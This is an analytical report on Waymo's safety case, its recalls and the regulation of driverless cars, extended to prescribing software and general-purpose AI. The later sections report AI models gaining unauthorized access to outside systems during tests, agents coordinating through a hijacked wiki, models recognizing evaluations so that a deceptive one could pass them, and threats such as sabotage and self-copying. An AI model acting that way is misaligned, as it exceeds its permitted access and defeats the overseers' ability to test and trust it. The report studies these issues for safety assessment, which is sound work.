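On a favourable reading, Waymo expects its tests to miss some problems and runs a monitoring programme for that reason. Its staff noticed the first school bus event before any police officer cited a car. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents. Engineers updated thousands of cars in less than two weeks, which a manufacturer could not do if it had to wait for owners to bring their cars to a garage.

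Waymo also filed recalls over faults that had caused no collisions. A company that waited for injuries before filing recalls would have fewer of them but a worse safety programme, so the number of recalls alone is a poor measure of safety. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

Waymo's criteria don't require perfection either, since the risk management criterion allows a release with known gaps. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and five did so in Austin on 12 January. If Waymo's cars do it less often per encounter, taking them off the road could put children in more danger from the human drivers who replace them.

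That argument has limits, because Waymo can correct a mistake in all of its cars at once. An avoidable fault may therefore be unreasonable even when human drivers do worse.

### The case that Waymo verifies its fixes poorly

The unfavourable interpretation is that Waymo finds faults well but is too quick to conclude that it has fixed them. It reported "successful validation" of the school bus update, but more incidents followed. It returned to freeways after the June update, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Three days after the November update, three more cars entered closed lanes.

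Much of the evidence also came from outside Waymo. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report, and Austin's school district kept its own count of violations. In May, Waymo chose to stop freeway driving after seven construction zone entries. In the autumn, eight incidents had occurred by 6 November, and the available accounts mention a software update but no pause. The wider pause came only after California had acted.

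The failures may have recurred partly because Waymo defined the problems too narrowly. The school bus recall report describes a car that starts moving because its software classifies the car as blocking the bus. The hazard is any Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, whether because of that fault, a different one or a remote assistant's mistake. A test could show that the repaired code worked while Waymo cars kept passing stopped buses for other reasons.

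Fixes for rare faults are also hard to verify. Suppose a car wrongly moves off at one in 1,000 school bus stops. If a fix did nothing, the car would still have a 37% chance of handling 1,000 stops in a row correctly, and a 5% chance of handling 3,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to one in 10,000 or lower, Waymo would need about 30,000 stops without a failure. Simulation can supply many of these quickly, but only if it reproduces the situations that cause the failure, including how remote assistants respond.

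The unfavourable interpretation fits the record better for the freeway closures. Waymo responded three times in about seven months, and each time its cars entered closed lanes again. New locations and more driving could explain some of this, but Waymo should have allowed for both when it returned to freeways. The question is still open for school buses, because nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA knows how the incident rate changed or what caused the later incidents.

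### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful figure for school buses would be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 stopped buses, by month and software version. If that rate fell sharply after 17 November 2025, the fix worked, though incompletely. If it barely changed, Waymo's validation missed something basic. Incident counts alone would mean little, since a month might have few incidents only because schools were on holiday.

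NHTSA's query could provide another part of the answer, because it is meant to establish what caused the later incidents. If the software was still moving cars out of the way of school buses, the repair failed. If most incidents came from wrong answers from remote assistants, the repair may have worked, but Waymo's review of the hazard was too narrow.

For freeways, Waymo would need to publish how many closures its cars encountered and how many they entered, both before and after the June update. Separate figures for the two generations of its system would also help. If most of the autumn entries involved sixth-generation cars, Waymo may have failed to apply a known lesson to a new system. If most involved fifth-generation cars with the June software, the update did not work well enough.

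Any forecast of closed-lane entries that the Safety Board saw before the cars returned to freeways would be even more revealing, because it would show whether reviewers failed to foresee the autumn entries or accepted the risk.

Engineers could also compare each autumn closure with the scenarios they used to approve the June software. If the tests included similar closures and the simulated cars stayed out of them, the simulator or the pass mark was at fault. If the tests included nothing similar, the test set was too narrow. Adding only the autumn closures could still leave the next unfamiliar layout untested.

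## Checks by regulators and outside auditors

Answering those questions requires access to Waymo's targets, forecasts and test results. An auditor has seen some of Waymo's internal documents, and regulators can demand others. But there is no public sign that anyone outside the company has examined the full safety case for a particular release.

### Reviewers inside Waymo

Waymo separates the people who write its safety case from the people whose methods it describes. Favarò and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to find facts that would undermine the safety case. They also chose the arrangement for efficiency. A writer from outside the company would be more independent, but would need a long time to learn how the simulator works and might miss faults that an insider would recognize.

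The separation is weaker among senior executives. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee that the Safety Board consists of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the company's co-CEOs (Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*). Peña therefore helps approve releases and also co-wrote the papers that defend the approval process. People who can stop a launch need to be senior, so some conflict of interest is hard to avoid, but that conflict makes outside checks more important.

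Peña also testified that Waymo issues no software update without this review. If that was already true in August 2025, the release that made cars drive past school buses also went through the review.

### The TÜV SÜD audits

The certification company TÜV SÜD has reviewed three of Waymo's programmes. Waymo announced the first review (Waymo, 2024) and the other two together in November 2025.

| Programme | What TÜV SÜD examined | Standard |
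|---|---|---|
| Work with police, fire and medical crews | Procedures, and the car's behaviour in closed-course tests | Industry guidelines |
| Safety case | Policy documents and interviews with staff | Industry best practice and ISO 15026-2 |
| Remote assistance | Training and daily practice, including a site visit of several days | Industry best practice |

The industry guidelines come from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). ISO 15026-2 is an international standard for the structure and contents of arguments like Waymo's.

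For the safety case, the auditors followed the process from writing a claim to finding evidence for it and keeping the case up to date. They confirmed that Waymo has a proper process and that staff follow it. Waymo's announcement does not mention auditors repeating any tests, reviewing the approval of a release or judging whether the targets were strict enough, so a safety case could pass this audit with a lax limit for injuries to pedestrians.

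Later events show how little a process audit can guarantee. Two months after Waymo announced the remote assistance audit, a remote assistant wrongly told a car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. TÜV SÜD's 2024 review confirmed on a closed course that the car could recognize instructions from police officers, but in November 2026 Waymo recalled its software because a car could stop following an officer's directions after something blocked the car's view. Neither event proves that the auditors made a mistake, because the software had changed since 2024 and even well-trained assistants can give wrong answers. An audit describes a programme at one point in time, and both failures depended on details of particular situations.

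### What California requires

California has the most detailed requirements of any place where Waymo runs a large service. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalized new rules on 28 April 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that applies to deploy driverless cars must submit a "comprehensive description of a safety case". It must cover malfunctions, weaknesses in the intended design, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV may consult outside experts, and it approves an application if satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which is also the top claim of Waymo's safety case. The rules set no numerical limit on that risk.

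The California DMV receives a description of the evidence and may not see the evidence itself. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The department chose not to prescribe a standard because no single one covers automated driving, so companies must explain which standards and methods they used. This leaves room for better methods, but the DMV has to judge whether each company chose demanding ones.

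Applicants seeking approval for ordinary cars must also complete at least 50,000 test miles in the conditions where they intend to operate. That distance is too short to show much about injury risk. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car would average 0.19 such crashes over 50,000 miles. Even a car with five times the human rate would have a 39% chance of finishing without one. Applicants also submit reports on collisions, hard braking and stranded vehicles, but to judge the risk of serious harm, the DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case.

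California's second regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses Waymo's taxi service and reviews its passenger safety plan. The January 2026 version of the plan covers topics such as rider education, support during a trip and emergency response. Reviewing this plan does not replace a review of the driving software.

### Software updates and service data

The DMV's review does not cover every release. A company with a permit must apply again, with an updated safety case, before it makes any of these changes:

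- a different level of automation
- a new type of road or a new area
- an increase of more than 15 mph in the maximum speed
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in snow
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

Software updates are not on the list of changes that require a new application. Waymo's permit already covers all road types, speeds and times of day, so the company could replace its driving software completely without applying again. An update like the one in August 2025 would need only Waymo's own approval to reach the public.

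Reviewing every update in advance might do more harm than good, since it would also delay repairs. A more practical rule would require companies to notify the DMV of major behavioural changes and submit predicted crash rates before release. The department could then compare the predictions with the actual rates.

California requires much more information once the cars are in service. Companies must give the DMV their full federal crash reports and quarterly reports of mileage and stranded vehicles. The mileage reports partly fill the gap that Teoh and colleagues complained about in their insurance-industry study, but the rule requires the miles each vehicle drove and does not mention miles by software version.

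Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. This improves on crash reporting because an officer can report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The DMV can then ask the company to identify all similar incidents, with video and the software version.

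The DMV can respond by limiting the number of cars, restricting them to certain roads, hours or weather, or requiring a person in the car. It can act immediately against an imminent hazard, as it did when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving in November. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has addressed the problem. Waymo decided for itself when to resume freeway driving in the summer, but this time the DMV has to be satisfied first.

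The DMV expects companies to refine the safety case throughout a system's life, but the deployment rules require an updated description of it only with a new application. The department could therefore receive hundreds of incident reports without Waymo having to show which part of its safety argument had been wrong.

### Federal, British and United Nations rules

As of early December 2026, no US federal rule appears to require a safety case. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects once the vehicles are on the road. In January 2025, the agency proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would include independent assessments of companies' safety processes.

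Peña asked Congress to make companies document a safety case and to create a national database of crashes and miles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would also require safety cases. In 2021, Waymo proposed to the US government that manufacturers certify their own safety cases as a first step. A law based on self-certification would raise standards for companies that have no safety case, but it would add little scrutiny of Waymo, which already has one.

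Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in 2024, requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a stricter benchmark than the one in Waymo's published crash statistics, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. The transport secretary authorizes vehicles and must monitor and report on their performance. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for authorization to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

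The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems goes furthest in linking a safety case to vehicles' performance on the road. It would require a manufacturer to have a safety case and an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles, and report safety problems. National authorities would assess this material before approving a vehicle type. A UN working party backed the draft in January 2026 and sent it forward for a June vote. New UN regulations usually take at least six months to enter into force, so even a vote in favour would not have made it binding yet. The United States does not take part in the UN vehicle approval system, so the regulation would not directly govern Waymo's American service.

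| Rules | Status | Safety case | Who judges it | Data from service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Proposals only | Not required | No one before release | Crash reports and recalls, not tied to a safety case |
| California | In force | Description required with an application | DMV | Regular reports; updated case only with a new application |
| Britain | Act passed, full scheme not yet running | Depends on later regulations | Transport secretary authorizes vehicles | Government must monitor performance |
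| United Nations | Draft, not yet binding | Required | National approval authorities | Manufacturer must monitor and report |

### Leveson on confirmation bias

Even a regulator who reads the whole safety case is reading an argument the company wrote in its own favour. Reviewers may adopt the writers' bias as they follow the argument, so Nancy Leveson's warning about confirmation bias applies to them too.

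In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft type with decades of service was safe anyway. Waymo's crash record could encourage a similar assumption about a new release.

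Favarò and colleagues require the writers of a safety case to record counter-arguments. They also say that Waymo built its case from test methods engineers were already using, rather than starting with a conclusion and looking for support, and that it published its approach so that others could criticize it.

Both help, but outsiders can criticize only the template, and bias would show in the entries, for example if the writers listed weak objections and left out strong ones. Waymo could address this more directly by paying a separate team to argue that a release is unsafe and giving the team's report to the Safety Board alongside the safety case. Waymo's internal reviewer looks for bias, but no one in the published descriptions has the job of arguing against a release.

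### Koopman on averages and secrecy

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped develop UL 4600, argues that a low average risk is not enough to make a vehicle safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which he wrote with the law professor William Widen, calls for a definition of safety that includes legal and ethical limits. For example, a fleet that prevented 20 deaths among car occupants but caused 5 extra deaths among pedestrians would reduce total deaths by 15, but it would leave pedestrians, who never chose to use the service, worse off. A fleet with a low average risk could also keep making a mistake that would count as negligence in a human driver.

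Waymo largely agrees that both average performance and single events matter. Favarò and colleagues reject choosing between them, and Waymo's twelve release criteria include separate reviews of traffic law and of pedestrians and cyclists. The school bus recall is some evidence that Waymo acts on this view, because no one had been hurt. Waymo has not published a list of behaviours that would block a release regardless of how good its average performance was.

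Koopman also objects to companies that ask the public to trust safety thresholds they don't publish. Waymo says it withholds its thresholds because there are no agreed measures. According to a reposted Verge article, a Waymo spokesperson gave another reason in 2023, saying that companies usually share complete safety cases with regulators rather than the public because the cases contain "sensitive and business-critical information".

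Regulators do not receive Waymo's complete safety case. California's rules, the strictest that apply to Waymo's main service, require only a description of it. Disclosing a target such as the highest acceptable rate of serious injuries would reveal little to competitors.

### A test the developer does not run

An outside body can avoid some of these problems by testing the car itself. Researchers led by the University of Michigan propose a programme for doing this. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the programme on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The testers treat the system as a black box, so they do not need its code or the developer's safety case.

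The first part resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in and yielding to a pedestrian. For each skill, the researchers use data on real traffic to create cases of low, medium and high difficulty. A high-difficulty cut-in, for example, requires harder braking than at least 99% of the cut-ins in the human data. The researchers leave out high-difficulty cut-ins in which no driver could stop. The system drives each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

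Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and collided with oncoming vehicles that strayed into its lane in 71%. It had no collisions with cars that cut in, but often reacted far more cautiously than human drivers.

The pass mark is strict, but the number of runs limits what a pass can show. The cut-in test had 108 runs across 36 cases. A system that crashed in 2.6% of runs, as Autoware did in unprotected left turns, would have about a 6% chance of completing 108 independent runs without a collision.

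The second part estimates a crash rate from whole trips in simulated traffic. Because dangerous events are rare, the simulator makes other road users behave dangerously more often than they really do, then corrects for this:

estimated crash rate = (sum of p ÷ q for every crash) ÷ miles driven

Here p is the probability of the dangerous behaviour in normal traffic, and q is its probability in the test. Suppose drivers make a dangerous cut-in once in 100,000 miles, and the simulator produces it once in 100 miles. Each resulting crash then counts as one thousandth of a crash. If the system has 20 such crashes in 10,000 test miles, its estimated rate in normal traffic is 2 per million miles. It would have to drive an average of 500,000 miles in normal traffic to have one.

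Autoware's estimated crash rate was about one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers checked their traffic model by having it simulate human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The trips also revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, a fault nobody had listed in advance. Its developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.

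These results show that outsiders can find serious weaknesses without relying on the developer's own tests. Engineers would also find it harder to tune their software to the changing traffic in the second part than to a fixed set of scenarios. The results don't measure Waymo's safety, though, because Autoware is mainly a research platform, and Liu and colleagues say it may not match commercial systems.

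The method can miss faults too. The simulator can make rare behaviour more common only if the traffic model includes it, so a model without police officers directing traffic by hand would not have revealed the fault behind one of Waymo's November recalls. The researchers also chose the 14 skills to cover common types of crash, so the tests might not include waiting at a school bus, where Waymo reported many violations but no collisions.

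Testing Waymo would require the company's cooperation, because it does not sell its cars or publish its software. By contrast, a laboratory can download Autoware or buy a Tesla, as the Michigan team did for a short track test. A regulator could make such a test a condition of a permit, both before the first deployment and after major software updates.

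## What carries over to other AI systems

Waymo's crash record is informative partly because of how taxis and traffic work, and other AI systems often work differently. Six conditions matter most.

| Condition | Waymo's taxis | AI prescribing in Utah | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can count the harm | Yes, sensors detect contacts | Partly, since side effects may appear weeks later | For everyday errors, but often not for serious ones |
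| Someone knows the exposure | Miles driven | Prescriptions issued | Conversations, but few of them could lead to serious harm |
| A human benchmark exists | Crash records | Physicians could judge the same requests | Only for ordinary tasks |
| Someone has to report failures | Federal crash reports | Physicians check a sample | Some grave incidents only |
| The operator can restrict the system at once | Yes | Yes, for new prescriptions | Yes, unless people have downloaded the model |
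| The system behaves the same in tests and in service | Largely | Probably | Uncertain |

### Prescribing software

Medical AI comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets software from the health company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot covers nearly 200 common medicines, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*.

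*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a staged release much like Waymo's. Physicians check the first 250 prescription renewals in each drug class before the software may act alone. After that, they check about 10% of renewals, chosen at random.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let software from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne, Becker's Hospital Review reported. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

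By the rule of three, 100 patients without a mistake would still be consistent with a mistake rate as high as 3%, and 500 with a rate as high as 0.6%. That evidence may be enough to justify the next stage for acne creams, but a 0.6% rate would be far too high for a drug that can be dangerous at the wrong dose, since it would mean 60 mistakes in 10,000 prescriptions.

Random checks can also miss rare mistakes. Suppose Doctronic's software wrongly renews one prescription in 1,000. After 10,000 renewals there would be about ten mistakes, and a 10% sample would have a 35% chance of containing none. Physicians also have to recognize a mistake from the information they have, and a renewal could look reasonable if the patient forgot to mention another medicine.

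Utah could create a human benchmark fairly easily by asking physicians to decide a sample of the same requests without seeing the software's answer. It could also stop new renewals immediately, although some patients would already have a 90-day supply.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that could do so if they recurred. But the FDA warns against calculating rates from these reports alone, because they are incomplete and don't show how often people used the device. Teoh and colleagues had the same problem with companies that report their cars' crashes but not the miles driven.

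When the FDA approves a device, it can also approve a plan for later software changes, including how the manufacturer will test them. California has no such arrangement for Waymo's software updates. Utah's agreements are separate from the FDA's system, and a state cannot decide whether the federal rules apply to a product.

Fortune (2026) reported doctors' warnings that Utah's Doctronic pilot puts patients at risk, and *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls it "a flawed regulatory playbook". But the pilot has two advantages over general-purpose models: physicians can check its decisions one by one, and a wrong decision usually harms only one patient.

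### Counting failures in general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can write programs, answer medical questions or operate other software as an agent. Some of its failures are easy to count, such as programs that don't run, but more serious ones can go unnoticed for months.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

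Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search had missed some transcripts with internet access, and a later check of those found a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

These counts are hard to turn into a useful rate. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second figure looks much safer only because the model had no opportunity to reach an outside system in most of those transcripts. Every mile a Waymo car drives on a public road involves some chance of a crash, so miles are a much better measure of exposure than transcripts.

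An AI developer may count exposure accurately and still learn nothing about harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on the contractors' chats for eleven months. Anthropic could count the chats afterwards, but if someone had learned something dangerous from one, the harm might come years later and never be traced to it.

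AI incidents are also reported less consistently than crashes. California and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents, but AI has no equivalent of the crash-reporting orders, which also cover minor collisions. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before the public did.

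Human benchmarks are hard to find for the most worrying failures. A model's coding mistakes can be compared with those of programmers, but there are no good figures on how often employees sabotage their employers. Such figures would still be an imperfect benchmark, because thousands of identical copies of a model can run at once, whereas a company's employees differ from one another.

### Three hundred years without a catastrophe

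Suppose a model handles a billion conversations a day, and its developer wants to be 95% confident that it would cause a catastrophe no more than once a century on average. The model would handle 36.5 trillion conversations in a century. Under the rule of three, the developer would need to observe three times as many without a catastrophe, or about 110 trillion, which would take 300 years.

More users would not shorten the wait. If the model handled ten billion conversations a day, the developer would collect evidence ten times as fast, but the acceptable rate per conversation would be ten times lower. Collecting enough evidence would still take 300 years, and developers replace their models far more often than that.

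One catastrophe per century may also be too many. That rate gives roughly a 10% chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years. If each one killed a million people, the average would be 10,000 deaths a year.

Waymo can estimate its injury rate because its cars have had 183 injury crashes. Society could bear the harm from these crashes, and Waymo could learn from them. If another AI system caused a catastrophe, the first one would already be the outcome that its developer had to prevent, and the developer may have no chance to correct the model afterwards.

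The calculation also assumes that conversations are independent, and often they aren't. If thousands of people ask for nearly the same thing, a clean result says little about unusual requests. Statisticians have a standard correction for groups of similar observations:

effective number = total ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

A million conversations in groups of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, are equivalent to about 2,000 independent conversations. If there were no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be roughly one in 670, compared with one in 333,000 for a million independent conversations.

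Developers could try to avoid the long wait by dividing the path to a catastrophe into steps. Suppose three safeguards must all fail for a catastrophe to happen, and tests show that each fails at most once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together at most once in a billion attempts. But if one in ten failures of the first safeguard has a cause that also defeats the other two, all three fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, which is 100,000 times as often.

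*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) addresses this problem with a method from system safety engineering. It treats the model, input filters, output monitoring, identity checks and incident response as one system, because they may interact in ways that testing each one separately would miss. The analysis can find shared causes of failure, but it doesn't provide the missing probabilities.

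### When a model recognizes a test

A general-purpose model might be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. Waymo's tests don't have this problem because the car has no reason to drive more carefully around a mannequin than around a real pedestrian, although engineers may still tune its software too closely to familiar tests.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported signs that its models recognized some of its simulated audits as evaluations. It chose its main case studies from transcripts where the model had not mentioned being evaluated, but said this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

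To see how much this could matter, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would misbehave in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognizes as tests, while a safe model would never misbehave. The model then passes all 1,000 tests it is given.

| Share of tests the dangerous model recognizes | Its chance of passing all 1,000 | Reviewer's estimate after the tests that the model is dangerous |
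|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.1% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

The tests in the last row provide no evidence, no matter how many are run. A pseudonymous writer on AI, nostalgebraist, raised the same problem about Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4 Opus, asking whether a deceptive model would have produced the same results. nostalgebraist doubted that the model was deceptive, but not because of evidence in the report.

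Records of ordinary use avoid some of this problem because the situations are real. They are still weak evidence about a model that would misbehave only when it had a lot to gain, since ordinary conversations rarely offer that opportunity. Waymo's record has no close parallel because its cars, though they can fail in rare situations, don't choose when to fail.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

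Since service records can't settle the question, researchers have turned to the kind of argument Waymo uses. Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) proposes four kinds of argument that a developer might make:

1. The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
2. Outside controls would stop it from causing one.
3. It could cause one but can be trusted not to.
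4. Other AI systems that have earned trust judge it to be safe.

Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) focuses on what a safety case should contain, namely safety objectives, arguments, evidence and a defined scope. Both papers take inspiration from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

The first kind of argument is the easiest to test. To argue that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, for example, testers identify the tasks an attack would require and check whether the model can do them. Britain's AI Security Institute published a template for this argument in 2024. Waymo can't argue this way, because any car moving at normal speed can kill someone. It has to show that the car drives well, which is closer to the third kind of argument.

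Unlike Waymo's safety case, an argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm also gets weaker as the system improves. The developer eventually has to rely on safeguards or on trust in the model instead.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases can be useful for AI but that AI researchers have borrowed too little from safety engineering. The authors mainly criticize proposals for AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. An AI safety case should therefore also cover training decisions, such as whether to change training methods to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

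By that standard, Waymo's approach is the better model because it covers development, release and service. Feakins and colleagues also argue that if AI developers use the name "safety case" without the methods behind it, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI.

Feakins and colleagues describe two objections from AI researchers. Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, a worry similar to Nancy Leveson's about confirmation bias. Bowen and colleagues fear that once a developer has one convincing case, "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case organizes evidence throughout a system's life, and that military safety rules require work to continue after release. This reply answers Bowen and colleagues' objection better than Greenblatt's,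 because a developer can keep updating a safety case and still look mainly for evidence that supports it.

One possible remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection is a strong reason against using both kinds of case, particularly when the developer writes the safety case about its own product.

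Other researchers are trying to bring the two fields together. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) both draw on standards for self-driving cars and on the proposals for general-purpose models. The first distinguishes the safety of a system in a particular use (downstream) from the safety of the underlying model (upstream). Waymo's safety case is downstream and covers a defined set of roads and conditions. A general-purpose model has no such limits, so its developer has to argue that it is safe in uses that nobody has chosen yet. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends methods from safety engineering but notes that they can be difficult to apply to general-purpose AI.

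### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Full reports followed in February and August 2026.

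Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment roughly means that a model acts in ways its developers would find unacceptable, rather than making an honest mistake. The report's argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to act against the company without leaving signs its staff would detect.

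The report divides misalignment into types that Anthropic knows about and types it doesn't, and breaks down the risk from each:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Waymo can estimate the terms of a similar formula partly from crash counts and injury data. Anthropic has to rely much more on tests, experience with earlier models and judgement, and it states its conclusions in words such as "low". It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

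Anthropic also claims to have considered enough ways for a catastrophe to happen. It lists eight, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself outside the company. thezvi objects that the company's having an answer to these eight risks is little evidence of how it would handle an unexpected ninth, because it prepared its answers with those eight in mind. Waymo had the same problem with its collision scenarios, but it could compare them with conflicts from road tests, and it found that a quarter of those conflicts were missing. Anthropic doesn't have a comparable supply of near-catastrophes to check its list against.

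METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

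If an AI system is safe because it can't do much damage, its clean record is no evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. Similarly, if Waymo's cars rarely injured anyone because they could not exceed 10 mph, their crash record would be little evidence of how safe the same software would be on a freeway.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

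In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined the February report's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found that a staff survey in the report had too few responses to support the claim and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, some of which appeared after the model's release.

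METR had much more access for a third review, published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers move faster.

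Even so, these reviews address whether the evidence justifies the conclusion, which Waymo's announcement of its TÜV SÜD audit leaves open. Waymo publishes detailed results from the road but not its safety case, and it could usefully publish that argument, as Anthropic does with much of its own. Anthropic can't offer a comparable record of outcomes, but it could usefully publish any outcome data it has.

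### Which of Waymo's practices to copy

**Stated criteria** carry over well if the developer commits to them before seeing the results, as Waymo does. Anthropic's August report lists how its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons have changed since the previous edition. thezvi finds the new wording for automated research acceptable but argues that companies need a much stronger reason to change a rule when a model may be about to break it. Outsiders can at least see that Anthropic's thresholds changed, whereas they couldn't see a change in Waymo's.

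**Staged release** works best when harm grows with use, as it does for car crashes, prescriptions and many everyday errors by general-purpose models. It helps much less with misalignment, because a new model's first users are usually the developer's staff, who may give it access to sensitive systems. In its report, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. The smallest stage could therefore be the most dangerous, and it needs its own safeguards.

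**Incident reporting** would be valuable even without reliable incident rates. Individual events revealed Waymo's school bus fault, and other developers could learn from an agent that broke into a real system during a test. A good rule would cover near misses as well as harm. It would also require companies to describe how they searched for incidents, because a search can miss some. Anthropic's first search found only three of the four incidents.

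**Comparing predictions with outcomes** is possible for common failures, and developers could start now. Before a series of tests, for example, a company could predict that its agents would gain unauthorized access to outside systems in no more than one in 100,000 runs with internet access. Three incidents in 141,000 runs would be about twice the predicted maximum. With so few incidents, the difference could be due to chance, but the company would have a specific reason to investigate before giving the next model more access.
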